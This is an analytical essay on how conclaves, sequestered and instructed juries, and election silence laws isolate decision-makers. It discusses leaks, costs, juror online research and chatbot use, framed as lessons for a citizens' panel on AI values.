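The Vatican can isolate people more easily than most organisers can. It covers less than half a square kilometre, and its government can turn off the phone network. The electors sleep in one building and vote in another. The 2025 conclave had 133 electors and a staff small enough for officials to vet by name, and the isolation lasted about a day. A national jury system has to isolate strangers in hundreds of courthouses at once, sometimes for months.

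The electors also believe in the oath. They have given their lives to a church that teaches that excommunication is one of the worst things that can happen to them. The threat of excommunication would mean nothing to most members of a citizens' panel on AI, so whoever ran the panel would need another penalty that members took as seriously, such as a fine or the loss of a fee.

Conclave secrets still get out. Cardinal François-Désiré Mathieu published an anonymous account of the 1903 conclave within a year. In September 2005 the Italian journal *Limes* printed what it presented as an unnamed cardinal's diary of that April's conclave, including vote counts. The journalist Gerard O'Connell published detailed counts for the 2013 conclave in a 2019 book. Francis described the 2005 voting in a book of interviews, but a pope can release people, including himself, from the secret.

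These leaks came months or years after the vote, too late to influence it. Secrecy seems to hold much better during a conclave. In 2013, just after the cardinals had elected Bergoglio, the Italian bishops' conference sent out a statement congratulating Angelo Scola of Milan on becoming pope, even though the conference was about as well connected as an outsider can be.

It is harder to check whether outside messages reach the electors. No one has shown that one did during a recent conclave, but a cardinal who received a message would have good reason to keep quiet, and no independent inspector tests the security by trying to get one in. The main reasons for confidence are that the conclave has few entrances, allows no phones and lasts only a short time.

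### What the choice can tell us

There is no agreed test of whether the cardinals picked the right man. Catholics may hold that the Holy Spirit guides the electors, but an outside observer cannot measure that. Recent elections have all isolated the electors, so there is no recent election without isolation to compare them with. The medieval elections allow a comparison only of speed. A quick conclave in 1276 elected Adrian V, who died after five weeks, while a very slow election without the decree produced Celestine V, who resigned after five months.

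Even today, a result on the fourth ballot could mean that the electors listened carefully to one another, that they had mostly decided at the general congregations, or that they began with similar views. Francis had appointed 108 of the 133 cardinals who chose his successor in 2025, so he had considerable influence on the result.

The 2005 diary, if it is genuine, shows how hard it is to interpret even a full set of ballots. Over four ballots, Joseph Ratzinger, who became Benedict XVI, received 47, 65, 72 and 84 of the 115 votes. Bergoglio came second with 10, 35, 40 and 26. Election required 77 votes, a two-thirds majority, so Bergoglio's 40 supporters on the third ballot could have blocked Ratzinger, but after a lunch break at least 14 of them stopped voting for Bergoglio.

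The electors who switched may have changed their minds about who would make the better pope, but John Paul II's original rules, which still applied in 2005, gave them another reason. After about 34 unsuccessful ballots, a simple majority of the electors could drop the two-thirds requirement and elect a pope by simple majority. That meant 58 votes, and Ratzinger had passed 58 on the second ballot. His supporters only had to wait, and the other electors could work that out. In 2007 Ratzinger, as Benedict XVI, restored the two-thirds requirement for every ballot, so a bare majority can no longer win by waiting.

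Nobody outside the chapel can tell whether the cardinals agreed mainly because they were persuaded or mainly because they wanted to leave, and sealing the room perfectly would rule out neither reason. A panel that deliberated about AI values in isolation would face the same problem. If its members had to stay until they agreed, some might agree in order to go home, and the final vote would look the same as if they had been persuaded.

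## Sequestered juries: what custody costs and what it changes

English judges once used confinement to press jurors to agree. A bailiff kept a medieval jury together without food, drink, fire or candlelight until all twelve agreed on a verdict. William Blackstone still described the rule in his *Commentaries on the Laws of England* in the 1760s, adding that if the jurors had not agreed by the time the judges left for the next town, the judges could take them along in a cart.

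Starving jurors did not always produce the verdict the court wanted. In 1670 a London jury would not convict two Quakers, William Penn and William Mead, of unlawful assembly. The court locked the jurors up for two nights without food, water or a chamber pot, and fined them when they acquitted both men. Edward Bushell, one of the jurors, went to prison rather than pay, and won a ruling that judges may not punish jurors for their verdict. Courts could still starve jurors who had not reached a verdict. Parliament did not let judges allow them a fire and a meal until 1870, and the jurors had to pay for the meal.

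Courts kept isolating juries, but their reason changed. They now do it because of the "real or perceived risk of outside influence", according to *Issues related to jury deliberations*, a Canadian review by the Steering Committee on Justice Efficiencies and Access to the Justice System. The US Supreme Court made publicity a central concern in 1966, when it overturned the murder conviction of Sam Sheppard, an Ohio doctor. Newspapers had campaigned against him, and they were on sale throughout the trial while his jurors went home every night. The judge sequestered the jurors only during deliberations, and even then let them make telephone calls without proper supervision. The Supreme Court said the judge should have raised sequestration with the lawyers himself.

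Custody also protects against tampering, in which someone bribes, threatens or lobbies a particular juror. The same officers can guard against both dangers because they control what jurors read and whom they meet.

### How much custody

Welty's *Jury Sequestration* describes full sequestration as keeping jurors together for the whole trial, with guards who keep news and reporters away from them. Under partial sequestration, jurors spend each trial day together in isolation but sleep at home. A court can also let jurors live normally during the trial and take them into custody only when they start to deliberate. In 2021 the court that tried Derek Chauvin, the Minneapolis police officer who killed George Floyd, partially sequestered the jurors while they heard evidence and housed them in a hotel while they deliberated.

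The lighter forms of sequestration leave gaps. A partially sequestered juror can read anything in the evening, and custody that starts with deliberation leaves jurors unprotected throughout the trial. The New Zealand Law Commission, whose work the Steering Committee summarises, noted that someone determined to tamper with a jury might not wait until the end of the trial.

Full sequestration is now rare. Welty, who teaches criminal law at the University of North Carolina, could not recall a single case in his state. *How Courts Care for Jurors in High Profile Cases* reports a judge's recollection that Brooklyn's federal courthouse has had only one anonymous, fully sequestered jury, for the trial of the crime boss John Gotti in 1992. Welty also found a 2008 article by Paula Hannaford-Agor that put the share of juries sequestered at 24 per cent, both for all trials and for high-profile ones.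 He suspected that it defined sequestration unusually broadly. The figures are hard to believe, since they would mean that judges were no more likely to sequester a jury in a high-profile case. Partial sequestration is harder to count because courts have no hotel bills for it.

Common-law countries used to routinely keep jurors in custody during deliberation, but many now leave the decision to the judge. England has let judges send deliberating jurors home since 1994, and the Steering Committee counted six Australian states that do the same. New Zealand went further by letting jurors go home after one day of deliberation unless the judge orders otherwise. Canadian judges still could not send deliberating jurors home when the committee wrote. According to Welty, Missouri requires sequestration in death-penalty cases.

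### New York lets jurors go home

The best evidence on whether custody does any good comes from New York. Until 1995 it was the only American state that required courts to keep deliberating juries in custody in every criminal case, according to *Continuing Jury Reform in New York State* (2001), a report by the state's court system. Before deliberation, the judge could choose whether to keep jurors in custody, and *N.Y. Criminal Procedure Law Section 270.45* still leaves that choice to the judge. In 1991 the state's highest court allowed defendants to waive custody during deliberation, but a judge could not normally send jurors home if the defendant objected.

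In 1995 the legislature gave judges that power, except where the charges included a class A felony, such as murder, or a class B or C violent felony, such as robbery at gunpoint. A break could last up to 24 hours, or longer over a weekend or holiday. Before each break, the judge had to warn the jurors about outside contact and tell them not to resume deliberating until all twelve were back. The legislature passed the change as a temporary experiment and told the court administration to report on its effects.

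The administration recorded 688 separated juries and tied one mistrial (about 0.15 per cent) to the separation. It found no appreciable difference in how long juries deliberated. Its 1997 report concluded that the increase in mistrials and costs that opponents had predicted had not happened.

Accounts of the same study also cite 935 cases in which nobody alleged tampering. The two counts are probably running totals from different dates. *Continuing Jury Reform in New York State* mentions an analysis in March 1997, when the law had spared nearly 6,000 people a stay in custody, and an update in April 1999, when the number had passed 14,000. At twelve people per jury, those figures imply about 500 and 1,170 juries, and both 688 and 935 fall in that range. This is an inference, and the counts may instead differ because one includes cases where the defendant waived custody. Either way, they probably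 overlap, so adding them to get 1,623 trials would be a mistake.

Lawmakers extended the experiment several times. In May 2001 they made it permanent and removed the exceptions, so judges could send jurors home in any criminal trial, including murder trials. Del Giudice (2011), in *People v Taylor*, credits the study with persuading courts and legislators that separation did not increase tampering or mistrials. The Manhattan jurors who considered the charges against Donald Trump in May 2024 deliberated for two days and went home for the night in between.

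### What the study could miss

The experiment left out the trials in which people have most reason to tamper with the jury. According to *Five Years of Jury Reform* (Vitullo-Martin, Maxey and Cesarini, 2000), a report for the Vera Institute of Justice, the state had budgeted for 1,400 sequestered juries in 1994. If that number stayed about the same, the 14,000 people spared in four years made up only about a fifth of the juries that would otherwise have been sequestered. When legislators extended the rule to murder trials, they were therefore relying on results from less serious cases.

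Judges also chose which juries to separate. A judge who had noticed a defendant's friends hanging around the jurors could keep that jury in the hotel, and presumably some did. The results therefore show how separation works when a judge thinks it is safe. The rule New York adopted also leaves that choice to the judge, so the selection matters less for judging the law than for predicting what would happen if every jury went home.

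Undetected contact is a more serious problem. A count of no allegations in 935 cases is statistically compatible with a true allegation rate of up to about one in 310, and the rate of actual contact could be higher because some contact may go unreported. The New York Appellate Digest summarises a case in which a defendant approached a juror at home during deliberations, and the other eleven jurors went on to convict him. That approach came to light, but a juror who had taken money would have kept quiet about it.

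The study was also not independent, because the court system that evaluated the results had asked for the change and benefited from the savings. Opponents also had an interest in the outcome. Vitullo-Martin and colleagues mention that the court officers' union, whose members earned overtime guarding the hotels, fiercely opposed the change.

The study also dates from before smartphones, when jurors at home had to make some effort to look into the case, so it cannot show how people behave with a search engine or chatbot on their phones. Del Giudice requires jurors to switch off their devices in the courtroom and collects the devices during deliberation, but jurors who go home at night get them back.

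The result is still useful despite these limits, because several hundred juries would have been enough to reveal whether separation commonly wrecked trials. Del Giudice goes further and calls the usefulness of sequestration "inconsequential", but the study cannot support that claim for the cases it excluded.

*People v Taylor* also shows how awkward a half-open system can be. In a Brooklyn murder trial in May 2011, a juror went to hospital with injured ribs on the third day of deliberations, after the judge had sent the jury home for the night. The defence refused to accept a substitute or a jury of eleven, and demanded a mistrial because the break had passed 24 hours. Del Giudice refused, reasoning that the legislature had meant the limit to apply to planned breaks. The juror returned the next day, and fifteen minutes later the jury announced that it had a verdict. It acquitted the defendant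 of all charges. The current text of *New York Consolidated Laws, Criminal Procedure Law* is more lenient, allowing a break for good cause to run until the close of business on the third day, or longer if the defendant agrees.

### The bill

New York's $4 million for 1,400 juries in 1994 works out at about $2,900 a jury, or $240 a juror. More than 80 per cent of the money was for New York City. (Del Giudice gives the same annual figure from the papers for the 2001 bill. By then many juries were going home, so the bill's sponsors may have been repeating the old estimate.)

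The 1995 law saved more than $1.85 million in its first two years or so, and nearly $3.5 million by April 1999. Of the early saving, about $1.4 million was for security, mainly overtime for the officers who watched the jurors, $412,000 was for lodging and $35,000 was for meals. Since security made up three-quarters of that saving, using cheaper hotels would do little to reduce the cost of isolation.

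Long trials cost far more. Welty cites nearly $3 million for sequestering the jury that acquitted O.J. Simpson in Los Angeles in 1995. The jurors and alternates spent 265 days in custody, and their number fell from 24 to 14, so the daily cost per person was between $470 and $810. He also cites an estimate of $360,000 for the jury that in 2011 acquitted Casey Anthony, a Florida woman, of murdering her daughter. It had 17 jurors and alternates, held for about six weeks at around $500 each per day. At that rate, keeping a citizens' panel of 100 people in custody for ten days would cost $500,000 in 2011 prices, not including pay for the members or for anyone running the discussion.

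Sequestration also places burdens on jurors that these totals do not include. In the Gotti trial, some jurors asked Judge I. Leo Glasser for conjugal visits, and neither he nor the colleagues he consulted knew what to say. Officials also have to decide whether a juror may go jogging, who goes along, and what happens when a relative falls ill. Welty quotes advice from the National Center for State Courts that judges should sequester juries only in the most serious cases and for "the shortest possible period of time".

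Jury service is stressful even without custody, so it is hard to say how much stress custody adds. *Through the Eyes of the Juror* (1998), a manual from the National Center for State Courts, draws on answers from more than 1,300 judges, jurors and people who reported for duty but never sat on a jury. About a third of those who reported for duty felt some stress, though few felt it at a clinical level. The share was 86 per cent among 37 jurors in death-penalty cases, and still 25 per cent among 432 people who never sat on a jury. The manual names sequestration as an extra source of strain in notorious trials. But those trials also tend to be longer and to involve more publicity and more disturbing evidence, any of which could upset jurors who are not sequestered.

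According to the manual, jurors found it stressful not to know what would happen next and to have little control over it, and custody takes away most of the control they have left.

### Who can accept custody

Some people cannot spend a night away from home at short notice. Vitullo-Martin and colleagues say that women, disabled people and members of some religions were disproportionately likely to ask to be excused when New York required custody. The court administration reported that the 1995 law allowed people to serve who had been unable to for family or religious reasons. Welty cites a claim that jurors also tend to drop out of sequestered trials because of personal hardship.

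The change's effect on New York's juries is hard to isolate because the state was reforming other parts of its jury system at the same time. In January 1996 it abolished the automatic exemptions that had excused about a million people, among them doctors, lawyers, embalmers and parents at home with children under sixteen. It also raised jurors' pay from $15 a day to $40 by February 1998. Among jurors who filled in an exit survey, the share serving for the first time rose from under a third in 1995 to over half in 1999. The end of the exemptions is a much better explanation for that rise, since most of these jurors would never have been sequestered anyway.

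The administration's evidence that some people became able to serve is more direct, although it doesn't include a number. Losing even a few such people would matter to a panel on AI values. A jury with no carers might still work out who committed a robbery, but without carers, a panel asked how an AI system should talk to someone looking after a dying parent would lack people whose views it was set up to find.

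### Custody and the verdict

Lawyers have made many claims about how custody affects verdicts, but only the claim about haste has had anything like a test.

Jurors, like cardinals, may agree just so they can go home. A judge in the Bronx faced that risk in October 2000 in a trial for armed robbery, a violent felony that the 1995 law did not yet cover. The jurors had spent two nights in a hotel and told the judge they were "hopelessly deadlocked". They could not deliberate over the weekend because one defendant's lawyer was observing a Jewish holiday, and the World Series had made the usual hotels unavailable. Both defendants refused to waive sequestration.

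In Webber (2000), *The People of the State of New York v. Eulogio Pena*, the judge sent the jurors home anyway, saying that three more nights in a distant hotel, with no chance to deliberate, might push them into a hasty verdict. The judge also saw no reason to think they would follow instructions at a hotel but not at home. On Monday each juror confirmed that they had followed the instructions. The jury deliberated for two more days, spending the night between in custody, and then convicted one man on all counts and acquitted the other on all counts. Webber took the two extra days as evidence that nobody had influenced the jurors over the weekend. That evidence is weak, since an influenced juror might also hold out, but the extra days suggest that the jurors were not in a great hurry.

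New York's figures on deliberation time provide a broader check on whether custody made jurors hurry. If it did, juries that went home should have taken longer, but the administration found no appreciable difference, which counts against a large effect. However, separated juries heard lesser charges, which probably take less time to decide. In a comparison with juries still in custody, the lesser charges could have shortened deliberation in one group while custody shortened it in the other, leaving the averages about equal. Time is also only a rough measure of pressure, because a juror who gives in to the majority out of misery may do so after two hours or after ten.

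The remaining claims are arguments from experience. Some critics expect angry jurors to punish one side, but a juror might blame either the prosecutor for bringing the case or the defendant for making it necessary. Others say that living together helps jurors talk frankly, or that it splits them into cliques, and both could happen in the same jury. New York's study counted mistrials, savings and hours, so it could not show whether sequestration changed who won.

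Critics also worry that friendship with the officers who guard the jury might incline a juror towards the prosecution. Jurors see the officers at breakfast and on the bus, and tend to think of them as part of law enforcement. The Simpson jurors did become attached to some of their guards. In April 1995, when the judge removed three deputies after a complaint about how they treated jurors, many of the jurors refused to start work and later came to court dressed in black. Five months later the jury acquitted Simpson after less than four hours of deliberation. This single trial cannot establish that sequestration leads to hasty verdicts, or that guards have no influence on jurors.

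In principle, researchers could run a better test by randomly assigning mock juries to stay in a hotel or at home and giving them all the same case, although volunteers who know that nobody will go to prison may not feel the same pressure as real jurors. Secrecy rules can make real juries hard to study. Canadian law makes it an offence for jurors to disclose what they said in deliberation, with very narrow exceptions, and the Steering Committee recommended only a closer study of whether to loosen the rule for research.

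The worry about guards would also apply to a panel on AI values. Staff would have to stay with the members, enforce the rules and deal with complaints. If the AI developer employed those staff, the members would eat every meal with people who worked for the company whose system they were judging.

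## Jurors with phones: isolation by instruction

Most jurors sleep at home and keep their phones. The judge tells them not to look anything up about the case or discuss it with outsiders, and trusts them to comply. This isolation by instruction costs a court almost nothing.

The ban covers accurate information as well as rumours. The Law Commission's *Contempt of Court*, a 2012 consultation paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, quotes two reasons given by the Lord Chief Justice. The defendant and the public are entitled to know what material the jury considered, and both sides must have a fair chance to respond to it, which they can't do if they don't know a juror has read it.

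Jurors broke this rule long before the internet, but it took more effort. They had to travel to a crime scene to see it, at the risk of being noticed, and visit the national newspaper archive in north London to find out about a defendant's past convictions. Now they can do both on a phone in seconds, unobserved.

### What 260 court opinions show

In *Jurors and New Media*, a 2021 study for the National Center for State Courts, Hannaford-Agor, Trochesset and colleagues tried to find every written American court opinion up to May 2020 in which someone alleged that a juror had misused the internet, a phone or social media. They found 260. They also surveyed 867 people, including 451 judges and 376 lawyers, about what had happened in their own cases.

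Online research was by far the most common kind of misconduct, with 187 instances in the opinions. Jurors mostly looked up facts relevant to the trial, the parties, and the meaning of legal and other terms. They were less interested in the lawyers, the witnesses, the judge or one another, so Hannaford-Agor and colleagues suggest that many were trying to make a better decision rather than just satisfying their curiosity. The Law Commission similarly says that some jurors want to be thoroughly prepared and some suspect that the lawyers are keeping things from them. That suspicion may be right, because the rules of evidence do keep some facts from juries.

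Even looking up a word can overturn a verdict. In 2010 a Florida appeal court reversed one because a juror had looked up "prudent" and brought the definition into deliberations, and the court could not rule out that it had affected the outcome.

About a quarter of the people surveyed had come across at least one incident in their own cases, and most of those had seen only one in their career. Yet 41 per cent thought jurors were likely to misuse the internet in any given trial. Hannaford-Agor and colleagues conclude that the real risk may be much smaller than judges and lawyers fear. That conclusion follows only if judges and lawyers hear about most breaches, and the study's findings on detection give reason to doubt that they do.

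Most of the incidents came to light only because the juror told other jurors, who then told the judge or the lawyers. In just over half of the opinions, the trial judge learned of the incident after the trial ended. In a few, it is unclear whether the judge learned of it at all, because the allegation first appeared in an appeal. The incidents in the survey seem to have surfaced earlier, and jurors or court staff reported more than half of them. The difference makes sense, since a judge who catches a breach in time can usually fix it, which leaves less to appeal and less reason to write an opinion.

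A judge who learns of a breach during the trial can question the jurors, correct the misinformation or replace a juror. After the trial, the only remedy is a new trial, and judges seldom order one. In 139 of the opinions, the trial judge decided that the misconduct had not harmed either side. The misconduct led to a mistrial in 13 and a new trial in nine.

Long trials, which give jurors more evenings at home with their phones, had more than their share of incidents. Only 5 per cent of trials in a national sample lasted more than ten days, but 19 per cent of the incidents in the survey came from such trials. The comparison is rough because the sample included only civil trials, while the survey also covered criminal ones.

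### Jurors who keep quiet

If a juror looks something up and tells nobody, the other jurors can't report it. *Jurors and the Internet* describes a federal trial in Miami in March 2009 in which a juror told the judge in a note that another juror had been doing research online. The judge questioned that juror, then all the others, and found that eight more had done the same. They had searched for the parties, read news reports, found evidence that the judge had excluded, and looked up terms on Wikipedia. The court would have recorded no breaches without the note, and only one if the judge had questioned just the first juror.

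Jurors who know about a breach may not report it. When a New York judge questioned jurors about another juror's improper comments, many hesitated to disclose them and others denied having heard any, according to the New York Appellate Digest's summary of a February 2026 ruling. Cheryl Thomas of University College London, who surveys real jurors in England and Wales, found in 2010 that 48 per cent would not know, or were unsure, what to do if something improper happened during deliberations. She later found that jurors were less willing to report another juror for misusing the internet than for bullying or possible jury tampering, because it made them uncomfortable.

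Some jurors also lie when asked. In a Los Angeles County murder trial over a shooting in May 2024, a juror looked at a witness's Instagram account and told other jurors what she found. She denied it at first and admitted it only after another juror confirmed the story, a fellow juror told The Signal, a local newspaper. The judge removed her, but the court had no substitute jurors left, so the trial ended without a verdict.

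Counts of known cases are therefore weak evidence of how often jurors break the rule. One count, published by the State Justice Institute, compares 90 known cases of internet misconduct with about 450,000 American jury trials between 2008 and 2010, or one case for every 5,000 trials. In Price (2014), *Survey of U.S. District Court Judges Finds Infrequent Social Media Use*, nearly 500 federal judges also reported that jurors rarely caused problems with social media, but judges can count only the breaches that someone brings to them.

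The number of known cases can also increase because more people look for them. The English Court of Appeal ordered four investigations into allegations about jurors' conduct between 1998 and 2005, and at least 27 between 2006 and mid-2012. Phones had become much more common by then, but lawyers had also learned to ask about phones.

### What jurors admit

Jurors admit to far more online searching than judges report. According to Casciani's BBC report *Do media reports influence juries?*, Thomas's 2010 study *Are Juries Fair?* covered 668 jurors in 62 cases at three courts. In ordinary cases, 5 per cent of jurors said they had looked online for information about their case during the trial, compared with 12 per cent in high-profile cases.

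These are shares of jurors, and a jury has twelve. If each juror independently has a 5 per cent chance of searching, the chance that at least one of the twelve searches is 46 per cent. At 12 per cent per juror, it is 78 per cent. The true share of juries affected is probably lower, because searching tends to cluster in certain trials, as it did in Miami. But it would have to be thousands of times lower to match the number of known cases. English judges dismissed three juries for searching in 2008.

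Thomas then asked jurors in 2012 and 2013 what they thought the rule was. Thomson Reuters' *Almost a quarter of jurors confused about rule on internet use* (2013) summarises her results. Of the jurors surveyed, 23 per cent misunderstood the rule. Most of these, 16 per cent of all jurors, thought it was stricter than it was, believing that they could not use the internet at all while serving, even to check their email. Another 5 per cent thought there was no restriction, and 2 per cent thought they could research the case as long as it did not influence their judgement. The 16 per cent were needlessly restricted but posed no risk to the trial, whereas the other 7 per cent thought they were free to search.

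In the same survey, 6 per cent of jurors admitted looking up legal terms, close to the 7 per cent who thought they were allowed to search. The published summary does not show whether these were the same people. If they were, explaining the rule better could prevent much of the searching, but it would do less if most of those who searched already understood the rule.

The Law Commission also describes older surveys from New Zealand and Australia. The 2014 blog post *Small Survey Shows Juror Misconduct Online May Be a Big Problem* reports an American one. The rates vary a lot.

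| Survey | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, 49 trials, 1998 | Any outside inquiry into the facts, such as visiting the scene | 5 trials (10%) |
| New South Wales, 41 trials, 1997–2000 | Deliberately looking for media coverage | 3% of jurors |
| England, 2010, ordinary cases | Looking online for information about the case | 5% of jurors |
| England, 2010, high-profile cases | The same | 12% of jurors |
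| England and Wales, 2012–13 | Looking up legal terms | 6% of jurors |
| England and Wales, 2012–13 | Looking up the parties | 1% of jurors |
| England and Wales, 2012–13 | Viewing the crime scene online | 1% of jurors |
| United States, 15 state trials, reported in 2014 | Improper behaviour online | No jurors |

Some of the variation comes from what the surveys counted. New Zealand's figure is a share of trials, so it would be much lower as a share of jurors. The New South Wales survey left out research that did not involve the media, such as looking up a legal term. Both surveys came before most people had the internet at home, let alone on a phone. Publicity also matters, since Thomas found that jurors were more than twice as likely to search in high-profile cases.

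The rates also depend on how honest jurors are, and Thomas regards hers as minimums. In her 2010 survey, 26 per cent of jurors in high-profile cases and 13 per cent in ordinary ones said they "saw" reports of their case on the internet during the trial, more than twice as many as said they had looked. The Law Commission suspects that some were reluctant to admit looking, but a juror can also come across a headline by accident, for example while checking the football scores.

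The American result is the hardest to believe, because none of the jurors admitted doing anything improper online but 16 per cent admitted discussing the case too early or with outsiders. Jurors may have thought searching was the more serious offence and kept quiet about it, although with only 15 trials it is also possible that few had searched.

This makes it hard to test an instruction with such surveys. A clearer warning may stop some jurors from searching, but it also gives the rest more reason to hide their searches. Either effect would lower the share of jurors who admit to searching, so a fall in that share would not prove that the warning had worked.

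### Explaining, confiscating and punishing

Hannaford-Agor and colleagues asked judges and lawyers to rate the usual precautions. More than half of respondents called each one effective or very effective. They were particularly confident in clear instructions that give the reasons for the ban, and more doubtful about banning phones from the courthouse, having jurors promise to obey, and trying to screen out likely offenders during jury selection. These ratings are only opinions, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody can tell how well any of the precautions work without knowing how often jurors break the rule.

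The case for explaining the rule is still fairly good. Most of the New Zealand juries made no outside inquiries, but the researchers found no evidence that this was because judges told them not to. Jurors often did not see why they should restrict themselves to what they heard in court. Someone who searches in order to be a good juror may well stop on learning that it is unfair to the defendant, while someone who is merely curious may not. (Telling jurors to disregard what they already know is a different kind of instruction, with its own experiments.)

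Courts could also give jurors less reason to search for answers by making it easy to get clear ones from the judge. In Thomas's 2012–13 survey, 49 per cent of jurors wanted more guidance on what to do if they were confused about a legal issue.

A pledge probably adds little. English jurors already swear to give a true verdict "according to the evidence", and some of them search anyway.

Taking jurors' phones away works only while the court has the phones. When the Law Commission described English practice in 2012, some courts held jurors' devices all day and others only during deliberations. In some courts, jurors kept their devices even during deliberations, although the official guide banned them from the jury room. According to The Conversation's *Juries need to be told how they're allowed to use the internet*, an Australian law reform report recommended that courts keep taking phones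 from jurors in court, but mainly to avoid distraction, since this has only a limited effect on jurors' research.

It can be hard to prove that someone has broken a phone ban. Massachusetts prohibits jurors from using phones during deliberations. In September 2026, the murder trial of Lindsay Clancy ended there without a verdict. Eleven jurors were ready to find her not criminally responsible for killing her three children, and one wanted to convict. Her lawyer alleged that the twelfth juror had used a phone while the jury deliberated, and asked the judge to obtain a record of that juror's calls and texts for every day of deliberations (Casey, 2026, *Lindsay Clancy's attorney asks judge to investigate the lone juror*). Nobody has charged the juror with misconduct.

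Clancy's lawyer requested the records of the one juror who had voted against his client, and had no obvious reason to check the other eleven. This makes enforcement lopsided, but at least someone has a reason to look for breaches after a trial. A citizens' panel on AI values would have no defendant, so its organisers would have to give someone the job of checking on all its members.

Courts can also punish jurors. In July 2011 a juror at Luton Crown Court looked up the defendant and found that he had once been acquitted of rape. She told the other jurors, who told an usher. The judge discharged the jury, and the alleged victim had to give evidence again at a second trial. The juror got six months in prison for contempt of court.

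In the Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015, Parliament made it a specific crime for jurors to research their cases. The Law Commission had recommended the new offence in its final report, *Contempt of Court* (2013), but expected some jurors to search anyway. The report gives the example of Maninder Pal Singh Kohli, who confessed to rape and murder on Indian television before his trial in England. The judge kept the confession from the jury, but any juror who searched for Kohli's name would have found the video on YouTube. The Commission therefore also wanted a way to have such material taken down for the length of a trial.

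Yong (2026) objects in *At the Edge of Reason* that punishment comes after the event and does little to help jurors resist temptation. It may also make breaches harder to find. The Luton juror went to prison because she told the others what she had learned, so future jurors might keep quiet instead. Jurors who already feel awkward about reporting a colleague might also be more reluctant if the colleague could go to jail. Under English practice rules, judges should urge jurors to report concerns promptly but are advised not to threaten them with contempt.

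A new trial protects the parties better than punishing the juror does, but both depend on someone discovering the misconduct. In 2018 a New York appeals court ordered a new trial in a murder case because a juror had exchanged messages with other people and browsed the web against the judge's instructions, then concealed it. The New York Appellate Digest reports that the concealment mattered because it had denied the defendant the chance to have the juror removed during the trial.

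### Asking a chatbot

In June 2026 a prospective juror in Paulding County, Georgia, asked ChatGPT about a murder case during jury selection and shared its answer with other prospective jurors. The judge held the person in contempt, dismissed the whole group and rescheduled the trial for November, according to Court TV's *Murder trial postponed after juror asks ChatGPT about the case* (2026).

Something similar had happened in Kentucky 13 years earlier, without a chatbot. A prospective juror in a civil case used a phone to look up Omega Flex, a maker of steel tubing, and learned that it had lost a similar case in Pennsylvania. The news spread, and the judge dismissed the whole group (Barrouquere, 2013, *Judge Dismisses Jury After Panelist Goes Online in Kentucky Case*). In both cases, the breach was discovered after someone shared what they had found. Ordinary searches still disrupt trials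 too. In the same month as the Georgia case, a Los Angeles judge declared a mistrial in a lawsuit against the singer Chris Brown because a juror had researched online and told the others.

Some courts have begun to mention AI in their instructions. The New Mexico Supreme Court's *Proposal 2025 012 Use of AI by Jurors* (2025) would forbid jurors from using "artificial intelligence (AI) such as ChatGPT" to research any issue, the parties, the witnesses or the lawyers. Naming chatbots makes it harder for a juror to claim that the ban covers only search engines. But a juror who gives a chatbot their own notes and asks which side has the better case may not think of this as research, because they are not looking anything up. An instruction would be clearer if it also told jurors not to use AI to summarise or weigh the evidence.

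Many jurors use chatbots out of habit. Half of Americans said in 2026 that they had used one, up from a third in 2024, according to the National Law Review's *A New Threat to a Fair Trial* (2026), a commentary aimed at defence lawyers. It argues that a chatbot is much more dangerous to a trial than a search engine. Someone who reads a Wikipedia article probably knows that it is informal and unchecked, while a chatbot can explain a legal rule confidently, with citations, and still describe the law of the wrong state or invent a case. The commentary identifies no civil verdict that a court had overturned because a juror used AI as of the end of June 2026, but it assumes some misuse had gone undetected.

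Errors alone don't make chatbots a new kind of threat. Before ChatGPT existed, an English juror researched the law on joint criminal enterprise online, got it completely wrong and explained it to the rest of the jury. The prospective juror in Kentucky told the others that Omega Flex had lost $10 million, when the real figure was $1.28 million. A chatbot might have got both right. A vague answer from a chatbot may also do less damage than a news page that accurately lists a defendant's previous convictions.

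Unlike a search engine, a chatbot can reason about the particular case. A juror who finds a page about self-defence online still has to apply it to the evidence. If the juror describes the evidence to a chatbot, it can argue that the defendant acted in self-defence and answer each objection the juror raises. Neither side's lawyers would hear that argument or be able to respond to it.

A conversation with a chatbot can leave better evidence than a search does. In another 2026 trial, prosecutors used the ChatGPT logs of a man accused of starting a deadly fire in Los Angeles (Thubron, 2026, *Prosecutors used a man's ChatGPT logs*). Logs like these could show a court exactly what a juror asked and how the chatbot answered. Without them, the conversation would be hard to reconstruct, because the same question can produce a different answer the next day. But a court needs some reason to ask for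 the logs, and a model running on the juror's own phone may leave no record with any company.

Jurors are less likely to suspect one another of borrowing a chatbot's arguments than of looking up facts. They catch one another mainly when someone mentions a fact that nobody heard in court, such as an earlier trial or a witness's Instagram posts. If a juror repeats a chatbot's reasoning about evidence that everyone heard, it sounds like the juror's own reasoning.

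A panel on AI values would be especially vulnerable to this problem, because its members would spend much of their time offering one another arguments. Someone who consulted a chatbot overnight could come back with a better case for their view, and the others would see no misconduct to report.

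## Election silence: restricting speech to a whole electorate

A judge can tell twelve jurors not to look anything up, but no government could ask that of a whole electorate. Election silence therefore stops campaigning and leaves voters free to read, watch and search. According to Greater Kashmir's *ECI enforces silence period* (2025), India's election commission says the pause gives voters a calm environment in which to decide, free from campaign influence.

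### Four laws

France, India, Poland and Australia all held elections under a silence law in 2025 or 2026, but their laws restrict very different things.

| | France | India | Poland | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Saturday 0:00 until polls close on Sunday, up to 44 hours | Last 48 hours of voting and the run-up to it, area by area | Saturday 0:00 until polls close on Sunday, 45 hours | Thursday 0:00 until polls close on Saturday, 66 hours |
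| Who must stop | Anyone | Anyone, though the statute exempts print | Anyone | Radio and television stations |
| Ordinary people's posts | Banned if public | Banned, according to the election commission | Banned | Allowed |
| Paid online advertisements | Banned, already for months beforehand | Banned, according to the election commission | Banned | Allowed |
| Penalties | Fine of €3,750, or €75,000 for publishing polls | Up to two years in prison, a fine or both | Fine of up to 5,000 złoty, or 500,000 to 1 million for publishing polls | Orders to the station, or a civil penalty in court |

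During the election weekend's silence, France bans leaflets, meetings, mass phone calls and any campaign message sent to the public electronically, as La Vie communale's *La propagande électorale* explained for the municipal elections of March 2026. An existing campaign website may stay online, according to a government answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. The answer also classes sponsored links as advertising, which French law already bans for about six months before an election, so the weekend's silence adds little to the restrictions on them.

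Poland's rules also apply online. The local news site OX.PL told readers in May 2025 that they could not post, share or comment on campaign content "even privately". This phrase could refer to private messages or only to posts by private individuals. According to Radio Kraków's *PKW apeluje o powstrzymanie się od działań*, the electoral commission does not judge breaches itself and tells people to report them to the police or prosecutors.

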